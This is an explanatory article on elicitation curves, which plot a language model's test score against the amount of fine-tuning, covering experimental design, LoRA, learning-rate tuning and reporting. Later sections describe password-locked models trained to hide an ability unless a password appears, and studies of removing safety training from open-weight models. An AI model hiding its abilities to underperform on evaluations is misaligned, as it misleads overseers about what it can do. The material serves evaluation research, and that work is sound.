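# Elicitation curves: measuring a language model's capability against the amount of fine-tuning

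## What an elicitation curve is and why one score is not enough

An elicitation curve is a graph of how well a language model performs a task after different amounts of fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at the task. The horizontal axis shows the amount of fine-tuning, usually as the number of training examples, and the vertical axis shows the model's score on a test. A model that does badly when simply asked to do a task may reach human level after training on a few dozen examples. A single score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much fine-tuning the model had.

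### Fine-tuning and its units

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which a large model has billions. Developers first set the weights by training the network on an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller collection of material, chosen for a purpose such as answering medical questions.

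The training material consists of examples, each pairing an input with the output the trainer wants, such as a question and its correct answer. Training software usually handles examples in batches. For each batch, it compares the model's predictions with the wanted outputs, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those outputs more probable. One such update is a step, or an "iteration" in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. In the glossary's calculation, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps. Three epochs would take 60 steps but still use only 1,000 examples.

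The budget, meaning the amount of fine-tuning allowed, can be measured in examples or steps. These can differ widely, since someone with only eight examples can still run thousands of steps. The number of examples reflects how much material a person must write or collect, while the number of steps roughly reflects how much computing the training uses. Viering and Loog (2021) warn in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that the number of steps can depend on the training set size and the batch size, so readers need both to interpret a graph with steps on the axis.

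The experimenter keeps some questions out of training and uses them as a held-out test, to check that the model has learned something beyond the examples themselves. The zero-budget score is the model's score on this test before any fine-tuning. Evaluators often call this score "zero-shot" if the prompt contains only the question, and "few-shot" if it also contains some solved examples. Both are zero-budget scores because prompting doesn't change the model's weights, but they can differ, so a report of the zero-budget score should include the prompt.

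### The definition

Fix a model, a task, a held-out test and a training procedure. Write $s(b)$ for the score after fine-tuning with a budget of exactly $b$. The elicitation curve is then

$$f(b) = \max_{0 \le b' \le b} s(b'),$$

the best score reached with a budget of at most $b$. At zero budget, $f(0) = s(0)$.

The words "at most" are there because more data can make a model worse. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) is mostly about such cases. If a model scores 0.61 after 500 examples and 0.58 after 1,000, then $f(1{,}000)$ is 0.61, because someone with 1,000 examples can use only half of them. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) defines its curve the same way for the same reason, though it reports that such dips are rare. Because scores are noisy, taking the best of several tends to give a slightly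 high estimate.

The training procedure is part of the curve's definition, just as the model is. It includes the choice of examples, the number of epochs, the size of each update, and whether training may change all the weights or only a few. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one base model on different sets of reasoning problems can give substantially different results. It also points to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam whose training material is mostly reading comprehension, while its test questions cover general knowledge. A flat curve on such a test may reflect unsuitable examples rather than a weak model. So it seems safest to read $f(b)$ as a lower bound on what the model could do with budget $b$, since a better procedure might get more out of it.

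An evaluator fine-tunes two hypothetical models, A and B, on the same task with the same procedure, and scores each by the fraction of held-out questions it answers correctly.

| Budget (examples) | 0 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The zero-budget scores are equal. An evaluator who tested the two models as they came, without fine-tuning either, would report a tie.

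### Why a lone score fails

A zero-budget score can miss an ability that a few examples would bring out. This is partly because pre-training rewards a plausible continuation of the text so far, which is not always the best answer the model could give. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, demonstrates this. The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved ones. Codex wrote worse code when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap was wider in larger models. A tester who saw only the results from the buggy prompts would have underrated Codex, especially its larger versions.

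Fine-tuning often closes such gaps, but the amount needed varies widely. Je and Raffel fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples on some tasks, while on others it hardly moved at small budgets and then rose steeply. The zero-shot score did little to predict which would happen, and tasks with similar zero-shot scores could need very different amounts of data.

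Later evidence supports this more strongly for models that start near the bottom of the scale. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games, written codes for molecules, web text and other material while withholding the training signal for one skill. They then restored the signal and measured how much data the model needed to acquire the skill. In 207 runs that began from models scoring near their floor, the starting score correctly predicted which of two runs would need more data in 53% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A predictor based on the performance of a normally trained model at the same stage of general progress was correct for 85% of pairs.

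A score near zero does not prove that a model needs much more training to show an ability. One of the molecule models was learning a notation in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. Without training on those digits, the model gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. Two steps after that training was restored, the probability was 0.36. These are small models of narrow subjects, and the experimenters picked which skills to withhold, so the exact figures may not carry over to a large commercial model.

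Testing every model after extensive fine-tuning can overstate the capability it had beforehand. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of virology papers would probably raise almost any capable model's score on a test of knowledge about viruses by a large amount, and might do so even if the same papers had been in its pre-training data. A high score after that much training would mostly reflect the papers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made the general objection before large language models were common. He argued that with unlimited training data, experimenters can "buy" as much skill as they like, which hides how well the system itself generalises. Chollet was criticising AI research that measured progress by skill at board games and video games, but his objection applies equally well to a fine-tuned language model.

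Some models cannot pass some tests with the amounts of training that people actually use, because real training sets are finite and some models are too weak to benefit from them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took snapshots of open models at many stages of pre-training and tested each before and after fine-tuning, on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning raised the scores of some snapshots that had been at chance level with a few-shot prompt, and more fine-tuning data raised the scores of still weaker ones. Below a certain point, though, even the fine-tuned snapshots stayed near the floor. Still, many models can pass many tests with enough training, so a score after heavy fine-tuning is ambiguous.

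Some researchers have proposed "train-before-test", which means fine-tuning all the models in a comparison on the same data before testing them. This addresses the unfairness that arises when one model has seen more material resembling the test during its earlier training. But it still measures each model at only one amount of fine-tuning, which somebody has to choose, and two correctly done comparisons can rank the models differently. With 128 examples, model A beats model B by 0.55 to 0.40, but with 512, B beats A by 0.62 to 0.56.

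The part of the curve that matters depends on who can fine-tune the model. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers users no fine-tuning, an evaluator may need only the score with good prompting and no fine-tuning. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, and evaluators have no good reason to assume that a person who wants it to do something dangerous would skip fine-tuning. Evaluators have to judge separately how much fine-tuning to assume such a person can do, and the same question arises whenever someone sets a capability threshold.

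### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can raise a score by bringing out an ability the model already has, which is elicitation, or by giving it an ability it lacked, which is teaching. For example, a model that learned Welsh during pre-training might answer a Welsh question when it is supposed to translate it. Ten Welsh questions with their English translations would make the task clear, but they would not be enough to teach Welsh to a model that didn't know it. That model would have to learn the vocabulary and grammar from the fine-tuning data, and would need far more of it.

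Whether an ability is latent or absent matters for safety. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a person with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas the need to teach an absent one is a higher and more predictable barrier. They also note that the two can look identical before fine-tuning, as they may in models A and B. Better accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the ability was latent, since elicitation and teaching both produce it. They therefore propose another measure, excess description length, which counts the useful information that training moves into the model.

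The Codex paper defines a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, can make it perform the task. The method must draw on capacities already latent in the model rather than add new ones. The definition depends mostly on this second condition but includes no test for it. The limit on data is little help, because pre-training sets are so large that a million examples would count as "much less".

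In many real cases, fine-tuning probably both teaches a model something new and draws out what it could already do. One of Marosi and Antal's chess models learned from games in which the replies to check carried no training signal. When in check, it put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal only if the king were not in check. But when there were several legal replies, the one it ranked highest was the move the player had made in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance. After the training signal was restored, the model quickly shifted probability away from the illegal moves, while its ranking of the legal ones stayed the same. The new training seems to have taught the model to avoid the illegal moves, while most of its ability to pick good replies was already there. The name "elicitation curve" is therefore slightly inaccurate,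 because teaching may account for more of the rise as the amount of fine-tuning increases.

### Where the idea comes from

The graph is far older than language models. Viering and Loog begin its history with the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 described how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer lists of meaningless syllables. They find "learning curve" applied to machines in a 1957 discussion in the journal *Philosophy* and in Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 work on the perceptron, an early neural network. They use "learning curve" for a plot of performance on new data against the number of training examples, and "training curve" for a plot of performance during a single training process. Many researchers use "learning curve" for both.

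Sample complexity, a related quantity from machine-learning theory, is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. It can be read from the same graph by picking an accuracy on the vertical axis and finding the matching number of examples on the horizontal axis. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) combined the two readings in what they called the "loss-data" curve, a plot of a predictor's error against dataset size. They used it to judge representations, the encodings of data that a predictor takes as input. They showed that several existing measures were either a slice through the curve or an area under it, and so depended on dataset size.

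A classical learning curve usually describes a learner that starts from nothing, so its left end is of little interest. An elicitation curve starts from a pre-trained model, and its left end is the score reported in most benchmark tables. Evaluators began to vary the amount of fine-tuning for several purposes at about the same time. Snell and colleagues did it to predict the abilities of future models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested how few examples would recover an ability that the researchers had hidden on purpose. Je and Raffel wanted to tell practitioners how many examples to pay for, so they held the model fixed and compared tasks, whereas a capability evaluator usually compares models on one task.

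The proposal to report capability as a curve does not come from any single paper, and it has no agreed name. Je and Raffel write "data efficiency curve", and Loog and Viering list "sample complexity curve" among their keywords. The term "generalization curve" can mislead, because Viering and Loog record it as a synonym for the learning curve, but in Google's glossary it means a plot of training and validation error against the number of steps.

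Papers also differ in how they measure the fine-tuning budget. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts the weights that training may change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. *Bits That Count* measures the information that a model takes in during training, and reports that a few bits from a single example can sometimes be enough to reach a large fraction of the model's best performance.

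## Running the experiment

To measure an elicitation curve, an evaluator picks a test, collects training examples that don't overlap with it, and chooses several amounts of fine-tuning. For each amount, they try a range of training settings, repeat training with the best settings a few times, and record the scores and how much they vary. Poor training settings make a model look less capable than it is, while a test that leaks into the training data, or that the model can pass by clever guessing, makes it look more capable.

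### The test

The evaluator should choose the test questions before training anything and use the same ones at every budget. None of them should appear among the training examples, even reworded. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist that this government body follows when it tests AI models. The checklist includes avoiding such leaks, setting a baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and running a pilot study. The Institute's examples of elicitation are prompts, tools and multi-step agent set-ups rather than fine-tuning. Leaks probably do more damage in fine-tuning, because a model that trains on the same question hundreds of times is likely to memorise the answer.

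A simple method is to split one pool of questions at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The evaluator uses the validation set to choose between settings and to decide when to stop training, and keeps the test set for the final score. Questions that share a source, such as several about the same passage, should go into the same set.

The test also needs enough questions. A score of 0.55 on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.016, so a test of that size cannot reliably distinguish model A's score of 0.55 at 128 examples from its score of 0.56 at 512.

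Some multiple-choice tests also reward guessing. WMDP-Bio is a widely used test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with four options per question. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the training examples have the same flaw, a model could learn to choose the longest answer and gain about 20 percentage points without knowing any more biology. Its curve would rise early and steeply, just as it would for a model with a hidden ability.

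O'Brien and colleagues made two cleaner versions of the test. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, corrected for length, without showing it the options together. This version has 1,076 questions and excludes those with options such as "all of the above".

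One of their failed experiments suggests that training can exploit these patterns. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to make their content wrong, then trained models on the rewritten papers. This often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology, although false papers should not teach true facts. They suspect that the papers made the models more attuned to biology in a way that helped them guess. An evaluator can check for this by fine-tuning a model on the answer options with the questions removed. If the model then scores well above chance on the test, the test needs to be fixed.

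### The training examples

Fine-tuning examples usually work best when they resemble the test in subject and answer format. They can come from the benchmark, experts or another model, but poor examples can limit the score.

The kind of training example affects what the curve measures. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models mainly on scientific text about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps, and then tested them with questions. The resulting curve shows how quickly a model picks up facts from reading. Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions with answers would probably show more about how well the model can use what it already knows.

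The examples at each budget should be a random draw from the pool. It helps if the larger sets contain the smaller ones, so that the 128 examples include the 32. A change in score between neighbouring budgets then reflects the added examples rather than a luckier draw. Each repeat of the experiment should start from a new draw, since with only eight examples the score may depend heavily on which eight are chosen.

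Validation examples take as much work to write as training examples, so an evaluator who tunes an eight-example run on 500 validation questions has not measured what someone could do with only eight examples. Je and Raffel capped the validation set at a fifth of the training set, which allowed at most ten validation examples for 50 training examples.

### Choosing the budgets

Scores often change fastest at small budgets, so the budgets should grow by a roughly constant ratio rather than by a constant amount. After the first eight examples, the budgets for models A and B quadruple at each step. Je and Raffel, whose study is a good template for the whole design, used 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. They trained their Llama model, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, separately at each size on each of the 30 tasks, which took roughly 200 runs for one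 set of curves. They then repeated the whole set with two more seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a run, such as which examples the software draws.

The table gives their median accuracy over the 30 tasks in the original set of runs, the median difference between that set and one of the repeats, and the largest number of passes each run could make over its examples.

| Training examples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
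|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Difference between seeds | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Most passes over the examples | – | 320 | 160 | 80 | 32 | 16 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Seven evenly spaced budgets up to 5,000 would have started at about 700 examples. By then the median had climbed above 0.8, so the evaluator would have missed most of the rise.

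Individual tasks differed widely from the medians. One task asks the model to reason about events in the order they happened, and another asks it to track who holds which object as several people swap. Llama's accuracy started at 0.25 on the first and 0.20 on the second, and fine-tuning eventually raised it to 1.00 and 0.95. But accuracy on the event task rose sooner than on any of the other 29, while the swapping task was among the slowest to improve. Across all 30 tasks, the rank correlation between zero-budget accuracy and speed of improvement, measured by the area under the curve, was only −0.31.

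An evaluator who stopped at 100 examples would have concluded that the model could not do some of the late-rising tasks, although it could learn them almost perfectly with more examples. A pilot with one small, one medium and one large fine-tuning budget uses less compute than the full set and can show where performance rises before the evaluator runs the rest.

These results come mostly from classification and multiple-choice questions. Je and Raffel used the same training settings for every task and size, so some of the late rises may reflect unsuitable settings rather than the tasks themselves.

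The differences between seeds were almost as large at zero budget, with no training, as at 50 examples. So some of the variation must come from something other than training, perhaps the choice of test questions.

### Fresh runs, checkpoints and repeated examples

Je and Raffel started each run from the original model. Doing one long run and testing copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints, takes less compute. The two methods give different curves, partly because the size of the weight updates usually changes during a run. In Je and Raffel's schedule, it rises for the first tenth of the steps and then falls gradually towards zero. At step 100 of a 500-step run, the updates are still at about 97% of their greatest size. A fresh 100-step run would end with very small updates, and models often improve noticeably in that phase. Checkpoints therefore tend to understate what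 a complete run of the same length could achieve.

The two methods also differ in how often the model is trained on each example. With a budget of 100 steps and 32 examples in a batch, a checkpoint from a run on 5,000 examples has been trained on 3,200 of them once each, while a fresh run on 50 examples uses each one 64 times.

Je and Raffel limited runs of every size to 500 steps, so the number of passes in the table falls from 320 to about 3. Few runs need 320 passes, and a model that keeps training on 50 examples may start to memorise them and get worse on new questions. They therefore stopped a run when its loss on the validation set (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answers) had not improved for some time, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Using checkpoints to decide when to stop a run is compatible with starting a fresh run at every size.

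Their curve therefore plots capability against the number of examples, with plenty of training steps available at every point. This suits an evaluator who thinks examples will be scarce, for instance because only a few experts could write them. If examples are plentiful and computing power is scarce, fixing a large training set and varying the number of steps makes more sense, preferably still with a fresh run for each number of steps.

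Batch size affects the result too, since smaller batches mean more steps in each pass. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that smaller batches give a lower validation loss when training is limited to one pass over the data. Two evaluators with the same examples could therefore get different curves if they chose different batch sizes.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

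Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on beside them. The weights of a language model sit in large grids called matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. The number $r$ is the rank. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, the matrix has about 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This saves a lot of memory, but it also restricts the changes that training can make.

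Je and Raffel chose full fine-tuning because earlier work had found that LoRA could lag behind it and was more sensitive to training settings. Later results support both points, though the gap can be small. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared the two methods 72 times on the same models, data and batch sizes. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower validation loss every time, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement. The shortfall tends to be larger at low ranks, according to *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The *LoRA primer* from Thinking Machines, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, reports that adapters work better on all the weight matrices than on the attention layers alone, even when the number of trainable weights is the same.

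LoRA generally needs a higher learning rate (the number that scales every weight update) than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines estimates that the best rate is about ten times higher, and warns that people who switch to LoRA often keep their old rate by mistake. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the median ratio between the best rates for the two methods was about 33, although a fairly wide range of rates did almost equally well. The best rate can also change with the rank, according to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*. Relying on a standard conversion factor therefore seems unwise.

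The choice of learning rates can easily distort a comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used both methods to train a small model to recognise unsafe prompts, at learning rates fixed in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 seeds each. In a later search over learning rates, LoRA's best rate beat its preset rate by 3.4 points, more than the 2-point gap between the methods, while full fine-tuning's best rate beat its preset rate by only 0.2 points.

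To estimate how much someone with the weights could get out of the model, the evaluator can try both full fine-tuning and LoRA at each budget and keep the one with the better validation result. O'Brien and colleagues instead averaged two runs of each method. That average shows a typical outcome, and it understates the best one whenever the two methods give different results.

### Tuning the training settings

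If the learning rate is too low, the weights barely move and the model looks as if it cannot learn, while too high a rate can damage the model. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, give a clear example of a curve that is flat because the learning rate was too low. They took Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and a version of it whose knowledge of hazardous biology they had suppressed with further training, and fine-tuned both on WMDP-Bio for ten passes. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the suppressed version's accuracy climbed quickly and ended above that of the fine-tuned original. At 0.000001, accuracy hardly moved for any version.

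An evaluator who had tried only the lower learning rate would have seen a flat curve and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. However, Muhamed and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, so much of the improvement at the higher rate could be memorisation. The experiment shows how strongly the curve depends on the learning rate, but it doesn't measure how well the model would have answered new questions.

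Tuning the settings on one model and reusing them on another is also risky. Suppose the evaluator found a good learning rate for model A, but it was ten times too low for model B. B's scores might then be 0.20, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.33, and A would appear ahead at every budget above zero. Something similar may have happened when Je and Raffel repeated their experiment on two other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with the settings they had used for Llama. On some tasks, fine-tuning did not raise those models above their zero-shot scores. A search over settings would be needed to tell whether the models had reached a real limit.

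Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched over fine-tuning settings in *TamperBench*, a study of how easily people can remove the safety training from models with public weights. They tested 21 models and ran 40 trials with different settings for each model and fine-tuning method, using software that picks the next settings based on earlier results. The learning rate ranged from 0.000001 to 0.001 and the maximum number of steps from 16 to 1,024. The search also covered the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank.

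They wanted comparisons between models not to depend on arbitrary training choices. They also cite a review of defences meant to preserve safety training during fine-tuning. Research on these defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when outside researchers tested them, the best lasted only several hundred. This suggests that falsely flat curves are common, at least when the people measuring them want a flat curve.

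Hossain and colleagues took the trial with the highest score after discarding every trial in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had dropped by more than 10% of its original value. Without this rule, the search sometimes picked a model that training had badly damaged, such as a Qwen3-8B model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with harmful requests, but it is unlikely to give much useful help.

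This is less of a danger in a capability test, because a wrecked model will usually fail that test as well. But a narrow multiple-choice test might not reveal the damage, so a check on general ability is still worth the fairly little effort it takes. The check needs a reasonable number of questions. Hossain and colleagues used 560, which gives a score of 0.45 a standard error of about 0.02. A 10% drop from that score is 0.045, so some trials near the limit will pass or fail by luck.

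Few evaluators can run 40 trials at every budget. With fewer trials, it is probably better to try several learning rates with one training method than several methods with one learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten versions of LoRA on a small Google model. All ten peaked at about 37% accuracy on commonsense questions when given a suitable learning rate, although one needed a rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's.

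### Taking the best score

Each point on the curve shows the best score achieved with that many examples or fewer, because nobody has to use all their examples. This is legitimate only if someone with that many examples could tell that a smaller set was better, which they could learn only from validation data. The evaluator should therefore choose the run with the best validation result and report its test score.

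Choosing the setting by its test score inflates the curve. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.50 under all 40 settings, and the test has 200 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of about 0.035. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 40 scores will be about 0.58 on average. With 2,000 questions it will be about 0.52. Different runs will often tend to get the same questions right, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

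Taking the best score so far can also make a flat curve appear to rise. Suppose fine-tuning has no effect on a model with a true accuracy of 0.50, and the evaluator measures it with the same 200 questions at zero fine-tuning and at seven larger budgets. The best score so far is the only score at zero and the highest of eight at the largest budget. If the errors are independent, it will average 0.50 at zero and about 0.55 at the largest budget, which looks like a modest improvement. The evaluator should therefore publish the plain score at each budget as well as the best so far.

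Hossain and colleagues chose the best trial by its score on the same test they used for their reported results, so their figures are probably somewhat high. That may be acceptable in a worst-case estimate of how well safety training holds up, but it would be a problem in a comparison where one model had more trials than another.

Validation works poorly at very small budgets. With ten validation examples, accuracy can only move in steps of 0.1, and many settings will tie. Validation loss, which Je and Raffel used to choose their checkpoints, is finer-grained but still noisy with ten examples. The settings for the smallest budgets can instead come from a pilot on a similar task.

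### What a small plan costs

For models A and B, the evaluator has five budgets above zero. With six learning rates and three seeds, a full grid needs 5 × 6 × 3 = 90 runs per model, or 180 in all. Working in two stages halves the number of runs. The evaluator first tries the six learning rates with one seed at each budget, which takes 30 runs per model. They then take the rate with the lowest validation loss at each budget and run it with three new seeds, because its first result may have been partly luck. This second stage takes another 15 runs per model, which brings the total to 45 per model and 90 for both.

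If a run takes 20 minutes, 90 runs take 30 hours. A search with 40 settings at each budget, followed by the same three repeats, would need 430 runs and about 143 hours. O'Brien and colleagues report that their 10,000-step fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. At that length, 90 runs would take about 64 days on the same machine.

Writing the examples may cost more than the computing. This plan needs 2,048 examples for training, about 410 for validation and perhaps 1,000 for the test. If an expert takes ten minutes to write each one, that is about 576 hours of work. The same examples can be used for both models.

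### What to report

Someone who reads an elicitation curve needs enough detail to repeat the experiment, and to judge whether a flat stretch reflects the model or the training. A report should state:

- the exact version of the model, and the prompt behind the zero-budget score;
- the test, its number of questions, the score from random guessing and from any known shortcut, and how the evaluator checked for overlap with the training examples;
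- the source of the examples, how the evaluator drew them, and the number of validation examples at each budget;
- whether the budget counts examples or steps, along with the batch size, the number of steps and the number of passes at each budget;
- whether each point comes from a fresh run or from a checkpoint of a longer one;
- whether training changed all the weights or only an adapter, and if so its rank and which matrices it covered;
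- the settings tried, the number of trials for each model, and the data and rule behind the choice of the best;
- any check on general ability, and the largest drop it allowed;
- the plain score at each budget, the number of seeds and the spread between them;
- the runs that failed or brought no improvement.

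## Testing the procedure on models with a known hidden ability

A low elicitation curve may reflect a weak model or a poor training procedure. The evaluator can't tell which from the curve alone, because they don't know how well the model could have done. One solution is to run the same procedure on a model whose ability is known. If the procedure fails to elicit that ability, a low curve on another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

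Researchers make a model with a known hidden ability by training a capable model to do badly under most conditions. The best-known kind is the password-locked model, which shows the ability only when its prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

### How researchers lock a model

The researchers start with a strong model, which they have fine-tuned to do well on the task, and a weak one. They collect both models' answers to a set of questions and build a training set in which half the examples pair a question and the password with the strong model's answer, and the other half pair a question that has no password, or a wrong one, with the weak model's answer. They then train a fresh copy of the strong model on this set. The copy learns to answer well when the password is present and to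 imitate the weak model otherwise.

Greenblatt and colleagues used the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" as their password and put it at both ends of the prompt. They inserted a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", in 80% of the prompts in the weak half so that other odd sentences would not unlock the copy. For most tasks the weak model was Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. They first trained it on the strong model's answers, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task.

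The score with the password, $s_{\text{pw}}$, shows what the locked model can do. The score without it, $s_{\text{lock}}$, is its zero-budget score. The evaluator then fine-tunes the locked model without using the password. The share of the hidden ability recovered with budget $b$ is

$$R(b) = \frac{f(b) - s_{\text{lock}}}{s_{\text{pw}} - s_{\text{lock}}}.$$

Suppose the evaluator of models A and B wants to know whether the procedure caused B's slow start, a score of 0.22 after eight examples. They take the version of B that scores 0.74 after 2,048 examples and use its answers to a separate set of questions to lock a fresh copy of B. The locked copy scores 0.74 with the password and 0.20 without it. If eight examples raise the score without the password to 0.65, then $R(8) = 0.45/0.54$, or 83%. The procedure can then bring out a hidden ability with eight examples, so B's slow start is probably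 due to B itself. If eight examples raise that score only to 0.25, then $R(8)$ is 9%, and the evaluator can learn little about B from its early scores.

### How many examples it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four tasks. They used 40% of each task's problems for locking, 30% for elicitation, 20% for the final test, and the remaining 10% to train the weak model. During elicitation they made many passes over a few demonstrations (examples of good answers), and they repeated each run with three seeds.

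| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of demonstrations | Examples that recover most of what fine-tuning can | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | 1 to 4 | Close to the password score |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4 | 1 to 4 | Close to the password score |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Reference explanations | 1 to 4 | Well below the password score |
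| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Correct answers | A few hundred | Close to the password score |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often produced most of the recovery, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, needed a few hundred.

This is probably because a long answer contains much more information. A correct choice among four options carries at most two bits, and a model can memorise a few letters without changing how it answers other questions. Suppose a locked model gets 65% of questions right with the password and 30% without. A correct letter is only about twice as likely with the password as without it, so one example is weak evidence of which behaviour the model should adopt. A correct 30-line program is much stronger evidence, because the model would almost never write one without the password.

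The number of examples on the horizontal axis is therefore not directly comparable across tests. Eight worked solutions can, in effect, provide more training than eight answer letters. Where a multiple-choice test allows it, an evaluator could include the reasoning behind each answer in the training examples.

When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on demonstrations for 512 mathematics problems from a single area or difficulty level, scores on the other problems rose about as much as if the examples had come from all areas and levels. This usually worked even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, transfer between subjects was also strong but depended on which subjects supplied the examples.

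### What poor demonstrations do

Explaining bugs was the one task on which the locked model never reached its password score, however many good demonstrations it was trained on. The reference explanations were valid, but the strong model had learned the task partly by reinforcement learning, which trains a model on graded attempts of its own, and this had made it better than training on the reference explanations could. The locked model came very close to its password score when it was trained on the strong model's own explanations instead. Examples can apparently be correct and still be hard for a particular model to imitate. A real evaluator would not have the strong model's answers, and so would have seen only the lower plateau.

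Incorrect demonstrations caused a similar problem on more tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model that often got the problems wrong. The locked models outperformed Llama-7B, perhaps because its mistakes were hard to copy, but they often stayed far below their password scores, and adding more of the same demonstrations didn't help.

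This failure is hard to detect, because the curve rises and then levels off, just as it would for a model that had reached its real limit. Evaluators should measure and report the accuracy of their demonstrations. If the curve levels off not far above the demonstrator's own score, the demonstrations may be the cause. The problem is most serious for the strongest models, because there may be no better demonstrator. The researchers point to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which involved fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They think their Llama-7B result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such tests.

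Fine-tuning the locked models on the weak model's answers also raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, even though those answers should have taught the models nothing useful. Good demonstrations raised scores much more. Any fine-tuning seems to weaken some locks a little, so a small recovery doesn't prove that the procedure works.

### Grading answers instead of demonstrating them

Sometimes nobody can write a good answer, but a person or a program can recognise one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several kinds of reinforcement learning. In the simplest, expert iteration, the locked model produced 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 graded solutions in total, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 from each round. Another method ran for 12 rounds. In each round, the model wrote two solutions to each of 1,100 problems, and training favoured the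 better one.

Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining bugs if the locked model was already right often enough. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and hardly ever found a correct solution. When the researchers instead locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning generally had no correct answers to reinforce.

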